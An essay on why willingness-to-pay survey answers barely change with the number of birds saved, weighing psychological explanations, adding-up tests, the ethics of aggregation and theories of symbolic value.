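Some evidence suggests that people treat public goods this way. Green (1992) found that raising the price greatly reduced the share of people willing to pay for consumer goods such as housing and hardback books, but had much less effect on the share willing to pay more tax for environmental protection or shelters for the homeless. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that a psychological model of altruism could explain what people said they would pay for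 environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. This suggests that people are less likely to think of a tax as a gift. But people also give flat answers about taxes, as in the American survey where they would pay no more to clean up a whole region than to clean up their own watershed.

Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, tested the contribution explanation more directly. They told people that the size of the programme was fixed, so a larger payment could not buy more of the good, and that it would go ahead only if more than half of the respondents were willing to pay their share of the cost. If people gave flat answers because they thought they were donating, these instructions should have made them more sensitive to quantity, but they did not. Some people may still have seen the payment as a donation, but the result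 is evidence against the explanation.

### Do large numbers feel alike?

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have suggested that people become less sensitive to each additional life as the number of lives grows, much as they barely notice one more candle in a bright room. This is called psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. People apparently wanted the institute to save a substantial proportion of those in danger, even if that meant it had to save more than ten times as many lives for the same money.

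Ordinary numbing is too weak to explain the flat answers in the bird survey. Kahneman and colleagues note that perceived brightness rises roughly with the cube root of the light's intensity. If concern for birds followed the same rule, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds would multiply concern by about 4.6. An answer of $80 for 2,000 birds would then become about $370 for 200,000, but the actual average was $88.

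People also neglect quantity when the numbers are small. They offered about the same to clean up four toxic dumps as 20, though they should easily feel the difference. A better explanation for the largest numbers may be that people can't tell whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot without another figure to compare it with. The results on grants suggest that many people judge by the proportion instead. In the bird survey, the proportion was small in every version of the booklet.

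### Eleven experiments

Baron and Greene ran 11 experiments to compare the rival explanations. They concluded that the results mostly counted against the contribution and warm-glow explanations, and against the idea that people have a limited budget for a type of good. They favoured prominence, the idea that people respond to how important a type of good seems and neglect how much of it is on offer. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes several of the experiments and calls the same idea the importance hypothesis.

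The budget explanation is plausible when people are asked what they would pay. If a household has set aside about $80 a year for good causes, it can't offer much more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. But a budget doesn't limit what people can receive, so Baron and Greene asked how much people would have to be paid to accept the loss of a good. These answers also rose too little with quantity.

Baron and Greene also reversed the usual question about safety devices. They named a yearly price of $50 or $500 and asked how high the risk of death would have to be to make removing it worth that price, rather than asking what people would pay to remove a given risk. If a tight budget makes each extra dollar harder to part with, the risk should have to rise more than tenfold to justify ten times the price. They found no sign of this.

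In another experiment, they asked what people would pay for each death that a device prevented. People gave about the same price per death whether the device prevented one death per million drivers or ten. This implies that ten deaths are worth ten times as much as one, which on its own would look like good evidence for the linear repair. But people give much flatter answers when asked for a total. Baron suggests that they choose a sum that seems to fit the importance of preventing deaths, and give it whether the question asks for a price per death or a total. If he is right, people aren't calculating what the deaths are worth in either case.

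Baron cites an earlier study by Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff in which people behaved in much the same way. Participants rated the seriousness of different causes of death as a multiple of a standard sum of money, which was $10,000 for some and $1 million for others. The multiples varied with the cause of death but not with the standard, so the dollar amounts they implied differed by a factor of a hundred. People were apparently choosing numbers that felt serious enough without working out what they came to in dollars.

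The prominence explanation also predicts that people will respond more to quantity when it is harder to ignore. Baron and Greene tested this with questions about paying higher taxes to prevent cuts to government programmes. The size of the cut affected people's answers more when they had to choose the percentage themselves, within a range, than when the researchers supplied it.

One result favoured a different explanation, that people forget about other goods of the same type. People were willing to pay $155 for insurance covering both transplants and expensive cancer treatments, but $180 in total when they valued the two separately. When Baron and Greene first showed them the full range of medical cover, they were willing to pay $163 for the package and $165 for the two separately. Forgetting may therefore explain why people value a package at less than the sum of its parts. It can't explain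 flat answers about different numbers of birds, because nobody answering those questions has forgotten another kind of good.

Prominence is the best supported of these explanations, but it doesn't explain why people value wildlife at $80 rather than $8. It is also difficult to separate from valuation by prototype, since in both cases the type of good determines the answer. The car safety results fit prominence somewhat better because a small change in one's own risk doesn't bring an obvious victim to mind. Each experiment is evidence against one rival explanation as the main cause, but some people could still be enjoying a warm glow while neglecting the number.

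### Why economists say motives don't matter

Many economists think this debate is irrelevant. Carson quotes Glenn Harrison's reply to Kahneman and Knetsch: "I call my utility 'jolly.'" Harrison meant that economists can measure how much people want something without knowing why they want it. If someone would really give up $80 to have the ponds covered, covering them is worth at least $80 to that person, whether they love ducks or enjoy feeling virtuous. Bishop likewise argues that cost-benefit analysis should include warm glow. He adds that the survey must use the real programme's payment method, because people may get less satisfaction from paying a tax than from making a gift.

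Carson says this argument holds only if people are really willing to pay and understand what they are paying for. He says that insensitivity to quantity suggests that one of these conditions has failed. So the argument can be used to defend answers based on unusual motives, but not an answer from someone who overlooked the number of birds.

It also leaves open what people would endorse on reflection. Two shoppers might both be willing to pay $80, one because they hadn't noticed the number and the other because they thought it was irrelevant. An economist adding up benefits can treat them alike, but an idealization procedure can't, because only the first shopper overlooked something.

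### What each explanation implies about the $80

If the shoppers were reacting to one imagined bird, or could not feel the difference between large numbers, they haven't yet considered whether the number of birds matters and might decide either way. If they thought they were chipping in, $80 is a reasonable gift but not an estimate of what saving all the birds is worth, so the linear repair would be a mistake because it would turn the size of a gift into a price per bird. If they were buying moral satisfaction, most of the $80 pays for a benefit to themselves. Some would still want to pay after learning this, while others would be embarrassed.

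If prominence is the right explanation, we should trust the order in which people rank causes more than the dollar amounts. In a study described by Kahneman and colleagues, museum visitors said what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. Those who had first considered paying $5 offered $20 on average, and those who had first considered $400 offered $143. The irrelevant figure changed the average offer sevenfold, far more than the number of birds had changed the shoppers' answers.

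None of these explanations shows that the expressive reading is correct, even though its supporters and the psychologists both talk about expression. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann's *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation* comes closest, arguing that ethical beliefs partly motivate many of these payments. But ethical beliefs need not lead to flat answers, since someone who believes they ought to protect wildlife can also believe they ought to protect more of it when they can.

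Kahneman and colleagues use "attitude" to mean a tendency to like or dislike something, which people can express with a smile, an insult or a donation. They think the feeling behind it arises automatically and can change with the description, so people may prefer meat described as 95 per cent fat-free to the same meat described as 5 per cent fat. A considered symbolic value requires some thought about what the payment stands for, but someone can feel sorry for a duck covered in oil and write down $80 without thinking about that.

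## What supports valuing every bird equally, and what does that assume?

The psychology explains how a shopper could arrive at $80 without considering the number of birds. Supporters of valuing every bird equally also have to show that the number should have mattered, and that the amount should have risen in strict proportion to it.

### A hundred small programmes

Suppose the government divided the oil ponds into 100 groups that each kill 2,000 birds a year, and asked people about covering one group with nets at a time. At $80 a group, the offers would add up to $8,000 per household. If it asked about all the ponds at once, each household would offer $88. Both plans save the same 200,000 birds, so the two sums can hardly both be what those birds are worth to a household.

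This partition argument has a gap, because each shopper who offered $80 was considering a single programme, and none said they would pay $80 a hundred times over. People often value a good less once they have a similar one. Carson and Michael Hanemann give the stylised example of Chicago residents who would pay $100 for cleaner air at home and then $30 more for cleaner air in the Grand Canyon. Residents who hear about the canyon first would pay $60 for it and then $70 for Chicago. Both groups would pay $130 in total. An analyst who added the two first offers would get $160, even though neither group was inconsistent.

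Peter Diamond, who led the 1993 wilderness study, later proposed an adding-up test that avoids this mistake. For any two goods A and B, it requires that:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, for someone who already has A and has paid for it)

In *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, Whitehead (2017) quotes Diamond's example of a polluted river basin in Montana. One group of people says what a partial clean-up is worth to them. A second group learns that the government has already committed to the partial clean-up and how much it will cost them, then says what the rest of the clean-up is worth to them. A third group values the complete clean-up. The average values from the first two groups should add up to the third group's average.

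The equation assumes very little. If a household would pay at most $80 for A, then paying $80 for A leaves it exactly as well off as buying nothing. If, having bought A, it would pay at most $8 more for B, then paying $88 for both also leaves it exactly as well off as buying nothing, so the two together are worth $88 to it.

Flat valuations can pass this test. A household that values the first batch of 2,000 birds at $80 and each of the other 99 batches at about 8 cents is consistent, so consistency alone does not require a person to value every bird equally. The household would be inconsistent if it offered $88 for all 100 batches but, after paying $80 for the first, was willing to pay another $80 for the second.

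Nobody asked the shoppers about a second batch of birds, but people in the wilderness study did get a similar question. They offered about as much to protect an area when told that one or two others were already safe as they did to protect a first area. Yet they offered little or nothing more for three areas together than for one. Carson objects that these comparisons assume the areas are equally valuable, though they differ in size. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, wrote that they knew of no survey that had passed an adding-up test. Few surveys have made such a test possible. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that let them judge whether the response to quantity was large enough.

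The same three researchers, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), then ran their own test on a package of improvements to rivers and lakes, which they split into four parts. The offers for the parts came to about $610, three times the $201 offered for the whole. Whitehead objects that the survey never told people they had already received and paid for the earlier parts. Without that information, the parts should add up to more than the whole, as in the Chicago example. The answers were also erratic, and the share of people who agreed to pay sometimes rose with the price. When Whitehead reanalysed the answers with three other estimates, the difference between the parts and the whole was statistically significant in only one. But in one of the other two, the parts still came to $168 more than the whole, and data this noisy could hide a large inconsistency.

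There is some evidence that people's valuations of the parts don't sum to their valuation of the whole, though little of it comes from clean tests. Defenders of the expressive reading answer the partition argument in a different way, by saying that paying for the whole programme is one act, not a hundred.

### Two per cent of the ducks

It is hard to say what a household whose values fall so steeply would care about. The obvious candidate is the size of the waterfowl population, since people might reasonably think the first million ducks matter more than the tenth million.

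The booklets described 200,000 birds as about 2 per cent of the population, which implies a total of about 10 million. On that basis 2,000 birds are 0.02 per cent. Suppose the value of having b birds is k × ln(b), where k is a constant. On this logarithmic scale each doubling of the population is worth the same, so an extra bird is worth half as much when there are twice as many. Preventing the loss of 2,000 birds is then worth:

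k × [ln(10,000,000) − ln(9,998,000)] = 0.00020 k

Preventing the loss of 200,000 is worth:

k × [ln(10,000,000) − ln(9,800,000)] = 0.02020 k

The second figure is about 101 times the first. Other curves give almost the same ratio, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and 2 per cent of the population is short enough.

| How value depends on the total number of birds | Value of saving 200,000 compared with 2,000 |
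|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 100 times |
| With the square root of the number | 100.5 times |
| With the logarithm of the number | 101 times |
| Rising towards a ceiling (a constant minus 1/b) | 102 times |
| The survey's average answers | 1.1 times |

The ratios exceed 100 because each death leaves fewer birds, which makes the next death slightly worse. Diamond (1993), in *Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys*, shows that this holds whenever extra birds have diminishing value. He compares it to insurance, where someone who could lose a large part of their wealth will pay more than twice as much for full cover as someone who could lose half that amount. If all the versions had described 200,000 dying birds and varied only the number rescued, the ratio would fall below 100, but on the logarithmic scale it would still be 99.

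Diminishing value of the total population can't explain a ratio of 1.1. If saving 2,000 ducks made the next 2,000 almost worthless, the 10 million ducks already alive should have made the first 2,000 almost worthless too. To produce that ratio, the value of an additional duck would have to drop sharply just above that year's population, even though duck numbers vary from year to year by far more than 2,000.

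The possibility that saved birds may not enlarge the population is also no reason to value the small rescue at $80. If the amount of wetland limits how many ducks can live, some of the rescued birds will take the place of others, which makes both rescues less valuable to someone who cares about the total number of ducks.

For some goods, the value of each additional unit does fall this quickly. Rollins and Lyke (1997), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, asked Canadians about new national parks so remote that only 3 per cent of those who voted for them thought they might ever visit. Biologists had divided Canada into 39 natural regions, 29 of which already had a park. People would pay $115 for one more park, $147 for two, $211 for four and $212 for all ten that were missing, so the last six together added about a dollar. Rollins and Lyke suggest that people were close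 to satiation after four parks, and that other surveys may have failed scope tests because they asked about quantities in a similar range, where additional units add little value.

This may well be true of parks, but parks differ from the birds in the survey. Ten parks would have increased the number of regions with a park by a third, and each would have protected a different ecosystem. Mallards are much alike, and the numbers in the bird survey never exceeded 2 per cent of the bird population. Even for parks the result is a little odd, because people who want every region to have a park should care about the last six. The information pack described the first four in detail, which may have made them seem more real.

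Carson and Hanemann argue that we underestimate how strongly public goods can substitute for one another. They use British data to show that food and clothing become strong substitutes if someone else fixes the quantities, even though demand for each responds only weakly to the other's price. Kahneman and colleagues reply that reminding people of substitutes barely changes their answers. They add that polluters would benefit if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes.

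It is easier to believe that the shoppers misunderstood the numbers. A shopper who took "much less than 1 percent" to mean half a per cent would have thought the largest number of birds was only four times the smallest. Carson and Hanemann mention a later version of the survey, by Hanemann and Felipe Vasquez, which used only percentages and found that people offered significantly more to save 10 per cent of the population than to save 1 per cent. If misunderstanding explains the original answers, the shoppers got the facts wrong, and the similarity of their answers doesn't show how they value birds.

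### Rescues and hatcheries

Diamond's calculation assumes that a household's wellbeing is its income plus a value that depends only on how many birds exist. Carson reports that Hanemann, and separately the economists Kerry Smith and Laura Osborne, pointed out that people would then have to be indifferent between a programme that stops birds from drowning in oil and a hatchery that breeds the same number of new ones. Carson and Hanemann ask readers to imagine the same choice with children instead of birds. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?*, conclude more generally that such tests are quite sensitive to their assumptions.

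They also show that Diamond's condition can fail under another common utility function, in which the value of money depends on how much a household has left. This objection is correct but makes little difference. In the simplest function of that type, wellbeing depends on the logarithm of income plus a multiple of the logarithm of the number of birds. A household with $40,000 a year that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would pay about $7,300 to save 200,000. That is less than the $8,000 or more that Diamond's function requires, but more than 80 times the actual answer.

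Carson and Hanemann give another example against the adding-up test. You would pay $50 for a shabby hotel room if it were the only one in town. Your employer then refunds the $50, a luxury room becomes available, and you would pay $200 for it. The test implies that you should have been willing to pay about $250 for both rooms at the start. That amount is right, although it seems too high when you can only sleep in one room. The shabby room makes the trip worth $50 more to you than staying at home, and the luxury room is worth $200 more than the shabby one.

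The hatchery objection is more serious because many people care about rescuing birds, not just about how many there are. Diamond's argument doesn't apply to them. But if they care about the birds that would otherwise drown, they need some other reason to value the later rescues less.

### One duck's death and the next

A duck that drowns in oil suffers as much, and loses as much of its life, whether it dies alone or with 199,999 others. If its death is bad because of what happens to the duck, the other deaths don't make it any less bad. There is also no fact about which ducks come first, so someone who values the first 2,000 at 4 cents each and the rest at a thousandth of that can't say which ducks are worth more.

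This is the moral argument for correcting valuations so that they rise in proportion to the number of birds. Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* relies on something like it without stating it. The essay advises people who want to be effective altruists to pay attention to the zeroes in a number, and they presumably already agree that the number matters.

To get from this argument to a straight line, we need two main assumptions. The first is separability, which means that the value of saving one bird does not depend on which others are saved. The total value is then a sum with one term per bird:

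V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

The second assumption is equal weight, which makes all the terms the same, so that V = n × v. Equal weight alone would not give this formula, because it implies only that swapping one saved duck for another makes no difference. Someone who values saving ducks in proportion to the square root of the number saved can accept that too.

Separability also rules out thresholds, which is the most likely reason for people to reject it. If a species has only a few thousand members left, saving 2,000 of them may decide whether it survives, and saving another 2,000 may matter much less. Someone who values a species, a flock or a working wetland will not judge each bird separately from the rest. Equal weight is also disputable, since a conservationist might value a breeding female of a rare species above a drake of a common one. These are good reasons not to adjust every valuation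 to rise in proportion to the number saved. They are much weaker for common ducks and geese, when the largest programme would affect about one bird in fifty.

### Do the numbers count?

Some philosophers deny that deaths add up in this way, even for people. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, because none of them stands to lose more than one life.

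Derek Parfit replied the following year that more people suffering means more suffering, even if nobody feels the total. Thomas Scanlon later offered an argument that avoids totals. Suppose we can save only one of two strangers, so we toss a coin. Then we learn that saving the second would also save a third. If we still toss the coin, the third person's life has made no difference to what we do, and that person can reasonably object. Michael Otsuka answered that the objection succeeds only if we consider the third person's claim together with the second's, so it combines claims after all.

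Taurek's view would give little support to the flat answers even if it were correct. It concerns cases where saving some people means letting others die, but a programme that saves more ducks takes nothing from the first 2,000. Taurek also accepted that numbers count when we rescue valuable objects from a fire, though he thought it a mistake to treat people that way. Someone who regards ducks as something like a natural treasure therefore can't use his argument to ignore how many there are.

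A more popular position is limited aggregation, which lets us add up harms of similar seriousness but does not let trivial harms outweigh a grave one. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match, and we can free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast. Most people think we should do so however many millions are watching. Alex Voorhoeve has developed this into a rule that counts a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Alastair Norcross objects that we already accept trade-offs that limited aggregation forbids. A higher speed limit saves many drivers a few minutes and kills some people, yet few of us want the limit as low as possible.

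Limited aggregation supports the linear repair for comparing one duck rescue with another, because the harms to each duck are the same size and can be added up. It is harder to reconcile with a fixed dollar price for each duck. Money can also save human lives, and at any fixed price, enough ducks would be worth more than a person. People who think that no number of ducks could be worth a human life must therefore reject the fixed price above some number of ducks, though that number may be well over 200,000.

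### Four cents or a twentieth of a cent?

Someone who accepts all of these assumptions still doesn't know what a duck is worth, because each of the survey's answers implies a different price per duck, and therefore different values for the three programmes.

| Answer used to set the price | Price per bird | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for 2,000 | 4 cents | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
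| $78 for 20,000 | 0.39 cents | $7.80 | $78 | $780 |
| $88 for 200,000 | 0.044 cents | $0.88 | $8.80 | $88 |

The highest price is about 90 times the lowest, and the data give no reason to prefer any of the three. Averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary mean is about 1.5 cents and the geometric mean is 0.41 cents. The best-fitting straight line through zero for the three answers gives 0.048 cents.

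The price per bird depends on the three programme sizes the researchers chose. We could argue for the price from the smallest programme because 2,000 birds are easier to imagine, or from the largest because people who heard about 200,000 birds knew how big the problem could be. But if the researchers had also asked about 20 birds and people had again offered $80, there would be a fourth price of $4 a bird. Wider context can change the price just as much. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which people offered $85 for protection against oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone, but only 29 cents when they divided up a sum for environmental programmes in general.

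The higher prices per duck are hard to believe when added up across households. The United States had about 94 million households in 1991. If all of them valued ducks as the Atlanta shoppers did, a price of 4 cents per household would make each duck worth almost $3.8 million. Even the lowest price would make each duck worth about $41,000, so valuing every bird equally can produce very large sums when surveys like this one are used in court.

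The price we put on each bird doesn't matter when we compare ways to save birds with the same budget, since the programme that saves the most is best at any price. It does matter when we compare saving birds with other uses of the money. Suppose a programme would save 20,000 birds and cost each household $20, or 0.1 cents a bird. It is worth doing if each household values a bird at 4 cents or 0.39 cents, but not at 0.044 cents.

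Diamond used the argument about consistency to question the surveys, not to set a price. He thinks the failure of these tests shows either that surveys can't measure people's preferences or that people don't have the kind of preferences the surveys are meant to measure. He suggests that people may care about the environment in general without having preferences about each particular resource. If he is right, multiplying a survey answer by a hundred doesn't give the value of a hundred times as many birds, because the original answer didn't measure a preference about the birds.

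### What the birds are worth and what a household should pay

People can value every duck equally and still refuse to pay $8,000. A reader commenting on *Scope Insensitivity* gives an example with swans. Someone who would spend $100 to save ten swans doesn't have $1 million to save 100,000. They would give up a night out to spend the first $100, but a car or a year's rent to spend $10,000.

How much this matters depends on what counts as the household's budget. Kahneman and colleagues dismiss it because the sums in these surveys are small compared with income, and the example of the household with $40,000 a year, which would still pay about $7,300, supports their view. Carson and Hanemann reply that most income is already committed to things like housing, and that people may keep a separate mental account for the environment. A household with only $1,000 to spare could offer no more than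 that, however many birds were at stake.

That is still far more than $88. For a budget limit to produce the survey's answers, the typical account would have to contain about $88, and people would have to spend nearly all of it on the first 2,000 birds. That limit can explain why the answer for 200,000 birds is so low, but not why the answer for 2,000 is so high. If the birds were worth 0.044 cents each, a household with $88 to spend would offer 88 cents for 2,000 birds and keep the rest. So anyone who thinks tight budgets explain why the answers barely differ has to accept a price of at least 4 cents a bird, which is the least believable of the three. In Baron and Greene's experiments, people also neglected quantity when no budget could have limited them.

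The same commenter suggests that people think about fair shares. If 2 million swans were endangered, the commenter might reason that one person in ten giving $50 would solve the problem, and so give $50. A fair share depends on the cost of the work and the number of people who contribute. If netting the oil ponds cost $94 million a year, an equal share would be about $1 per household, whether the nets saved 2,000 birds or 200,000. The value of the birds matters only for deciding whether the work is worth doing.

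This is a sensible way to decide on a donation, although Baron and Greene's experiments are evidence against it being the main reason that people's answers barely change with the number of birds. A donor who values every bird equally might give $80 whether a programme saves 2,000 ducks or 200,000. But if they could choose between the two programmes, they should give to the larger one.

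## Can it be reasonable to pay for what a gesture expresses?

The arguments for valuing every bird equally depend on the premise that a payment is a way to save birds. But many sensible actions aren't meant to produce an amount of anything. A town lays one wreath at its war memorial whether the memorial lists 50 names or 500. A citizen casts one vote for a law, and nobody accuses them of undervaluing it if it turns out to help ten times as many people as they thought. *Understanding Symbolic Value* (2015) opens with the French flag that Facebook offered its users to lay over their profile pictures after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. The same flag would have been enough if 260 people had died.

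Numbers still matter a little in these cases. The Paris attacks were the deadliest in France since the Second World War, which is presumably one reason so many people wanted to respond at all. A very cheap wreath can also be an insult. But once an occasion calls for a gesture, making a decent one bigger adds little. If paying for nets over oil ponds is a gesture of this kind, it makes sense to offer $80 for 2,000 birds and about the same for 200,000.

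### A place for symbols in decision theory

In standard decision theory, an act gets its value from what it is likely to cause. If paying for nets will save birds, some of the value of the saved birds passes back to the act of paying. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, proposed that value can also pass back along symbolic connections. An act that stands for a larger situation takes on some of the value of that situation, even if it does nothing to bring it about. Nozick calls this symbolic utility, and adds it to a rule for choosing between acts:

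DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

DV(A) is the "decision-value" of act A, and a rational person picks the act with the highest decision-value. CEU is the expected value of what the act would cause. EEU is the expected value of what the act is evidence for, even if the act doesn't cause it, as when Calvinists looked for signs in their own lives that God had already chosen them. SU is the act's symbolic utility. Each W is the weight that the term it multiplies deserves. Nozick kept the rule in *The Nature of Rationality*, the 1993 book that grew out of these lectures.

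Symbolic utility needs its own term because, unlike the expected value of an outcome, it doesn't shrink in proportion to probability. For someone who cares only about the number of birds saved, a one-in-ten chance of saving ten birds is worth about as much as saving one for certain. But a guest who will come to your wedding only if a ten-sided die lands on one doesn't show a tenth of the loyalty of a friend who is sure to come. Nozick's argument is about probabilities, but one of his footnotes partly extends it to quantities. Ending an evil completely has a symbolic meaning, so people see a bigger difference between one case and none than between two cases and one. Nozick compares this to inflation, which worries people more when it rises from 9 to 10 per cent than from 16 to 17, only because 10 has two digits.

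This suggests why the three groups in the bird survey gave similar answers. Each version of the booklet described a plan to prevent all the deaths it mentioned, so every group could see themselves as ending the problem. But the idea doesn't explain well the answers about toxic waste dumps in Kahneman and Ritov's study. People offered about $20 whether the cleanup covered four dumps or all 20, even though only cleaning up all 20 would have ended the problem.

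The rule also permits a great deal, because Nozick does not say how large the weights should be and allows them to differ between kinds of decision. He says he would welcome a theory that restricted them. So we can use the rule to show that it is sometimes rational to pay for a symbol, but not to judge whether $80 is a reasonable sum.

### Being for something

Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, considers why it should matter what an act stands for if the act changes nothing. He uses a story about the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who resisted the Nazis and died for his part in a plot against Hitler. In June 1940 Bonhoeffer was sitting with a friend in a German café when the loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. People jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to his friend to do the same, because they would need to take risks for more important things.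 Adams doesn't blame him, but thinks refusing would also have been admirable, even though it would probably have achieved nothing.

Adams explains this by saying that being a good person includes being for good things and against bad ones, and that we often need symbols to do so. Unlike a dog, which can like gentle treatment but can't favour gentleness in general, people have words and rituals for expressing such a view to others or to themselves. They can also stand for far more than they can achieve. One person can help only a few of the world's animals, but can side with wildlife as a whole through a symbolic act. This is probably the best reason for thinking that a gesture need not grow with the number of birds, since wildlife as a whole is the same cause however many ducks are in the ponds.

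However, Adams thinks symbols matter most when we are helpless. Most of us can do nothing about a friend's illness, so we send cards and flowers, which are valuable mainly because they show we are on the friend's side. When someone has a realistic chance of doing good on a significant scale, Adams says that this should usually seem more important than a purely symbolic act. If Bonhoeffer could have guaranteed the overthrow of the regime by pretending to be a Nazi, it would have been irresponsible not to salute. The shoppers in Atlanta were considering an effective practical measure, so by Adams's own standard they should have cared quite a lot about how well it would work.

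### Caring about birds

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995; first published 1993) that to value a thing is to have a whole set of attitudes towards it, which shape what we notice, feel, think about and do. Parents who love their children are happy when the children succeed and alarmed when they get hurt. What they do for their children makes sense as an expression of that love, and we would misunderstand them if we described them as producing as much child welfare as possible.

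A thing's value can also depend on a relationship. Someone may treasure an ugly, useless present because a loved one gave it to them. *Making Sense of Value*, Piper's (1996) review of Anderson's book, quotes Anderson's remark that it would make sense to stop cherishing an ugly bracelet if the friend who gave it became an enemy. The bracelet itself would not have changed. If payments for wildlife are like this, we would not expect to learn their value by counting what the money buys.

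Anderson adds that expressing an attitude depends on shared norms, so you can't honour someone without doing something that your society recognises as honouring them, such as applauding or treating them with deference. Piper thinks this is too strict. Piper's example is a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her a jewellery box containing a brooch with a clown's face on it. The man may still love her even though he has expressed himself badly.

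The $80 is hard to interpret on either view. There is no custom about how much money counts as standing up for ducks, so on Anderson's account it is unclear what a figure on a survey form expresses. On Piper's account the figure may express something sincere, but nobody reading the form can tell what. The median answer in all three versions of the bird survey was $25, which looks like a round sum that people consider a respectable donation. That would be a kind of norm, but people also write round numbers when they have no idea what to write.

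### Judging as a citizen

People who answer a question about money are sometimes giving an opinion about what is right. Sagoff's *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981) begins in Lewiston, New York, where the government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. At a conference there, parents described their terror at hearing that local children had leukaemia, and officials told them their fears were groundless. Sagoff argues that we misunderstand political questions like this if we treat them as economic ones. People want things for themselves as consumers and trade them off against each other, but as citizens they have views about what their community ought to do and give reasons for them.

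The same person can reach opposite conclusions in the two roles. A tourist may be glad to find a hamburger restaurant on a historic battlefield and still think that nobody should have been allowed to build it. An economist who watched the tourist spend money there would learn nothing about that opinion. Sagoff (1998) later argues in *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods* that people's judgments about policy can express principled views instead of preferences.

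Some evidence suggests that people answer environmental surveys as citizens. *Ethical Motives and Charitable Contributions in Contingent Valuation* (Spash, 2000) reports that people will pay more to prevent damage caused by humans than to prevent the same damage when nature causes it. This makes sense if they are objecting to what somebody did, but would be odd if they were simply buying undamaged nature. People were also to blame for the oil ponds, so answers about them may express the same objection.

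If the shoppers were answering as citizens, that would explain why the number of birds made so little difference. Someone who believes that oil companies must not leave open pits of oil where birds will land in them believes it whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die. But such a belief doesn't imply any particular dollar amount, which is a problem for this defence of their answers. The people in the bird survey who most clearly answered as citizens were the protesters who wrote $0 because they thought the oil companies should pay, and the famous averages exclude them.

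Citizens don't always ignore numbers. A citizen deciding which of two conservation programmes the government should fund first has good reason to ask how many animals each would save.

### Putting a price on the gesture

The simplest way to combine a gesture with concern for the birds is to add them together:

WTP = s + c × n

Here n is the number of birds saved, c is what the household would pay for each one, and s is what it would pay for the gesture. This follows from Nozick's rule if we leave out the evidential term. Suppose a household pays p dollars and the nets save n birds for certain. The decision-value of paying is then:

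DV = Wc × (c × n − p) + Ws × SU

The household should be willing to pay until this falls to zero, which happens when p = c × n + (Ws/Wc) × SU. The last term doesn't depend on the number of birds, so it is the s in the simpler formula.

We can split the survey's answers for the smallest and largest numbers of birds as we did for warm glow. The price per bird, c, is $8 ÷ 198,000, or about 0.004 cents, and the gesture, s, is worth $79.92.

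| Birds saved each year | Gesture | Birds | Total | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $79.92 | $0.08 | $80.00 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $79.92 | $0.81 | $80.73 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $79.92 | $8.08 | $88.00 | $88 |

The model fits well, but this is weak evidence for it, because it has two adjustable numbers and only three answers to match. We also can't tell from the survey whether c is above zero, and so whether households pay only for the gesture or also care slightly about each bird. The margin of error on the $8 gap was about $29 either way, so c could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.019 cents.

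The gesture model explains why, in the flat answers, the first ducks seem to be worth so much more than the rest. Every duck is worth the same in this model, but the household pays more for the first batch because that is when it makes the gesture.

It also gives a less extravagant price for each bird than the linear repair does. At 0.004 cents per household, each duck is worth about $3,800 across all American households. The linear repair makes each duck worth at least $41,000 because it counts the whole payment as payment for birds.

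On the other hand, people who feel strongly about a species should presumably have a higher c for it. In Kahneman and Ritov's experiment on coastal preserves, a steeper decline added about the same number of dollars for popular and unpopular animals. Kahneman and colleagues consider this an error because they think people should multiply how much they care by how much is at stake. A defender of the gesture model can reply that it is fine to add two different things, such as a gesture and a number of rescued animals, but must still explain why people did not put a higher price on each animal of the species they liked most.

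### Not a glow, a signal or a full stomach

The arithmetic is the same whether s is the value of a gesture or of a warm glow. To find out what s is, we would need to know what would make the person stop paying.

| What the payer wants | Would they pay if nobody ever knew? | Would they pay if a pill gave them the same feeling? | Would they pay if plenty of birds were already safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
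| To stand up for wildlife (symbolic value) | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The satisfaction of giving (warm glow) | Yes | No | Yes |
| To show others what they are like (signalling) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enough birds (satiable value) | Yes | Yes | No |

Paying for what a gesture expresses differs from paying for warm glow because any good feeling depends on the act already meaning something. Adams considers the suggestion that Bonhoeffer should have refused to salute because saluting would harm his own moral life. He agrees that it would if Bonhoeffer saw the salute as a betrayal, but this doesn't explain why it would be right to see it that way. Similarly, someone who feels good about having stood up for wild birds must think that standing up for them is worth doing. Spash also points out that researchers studying moral satisfaction did not investigate whether flat payments came from people buying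 a good feeling or from people who think some things are right whatever the results.

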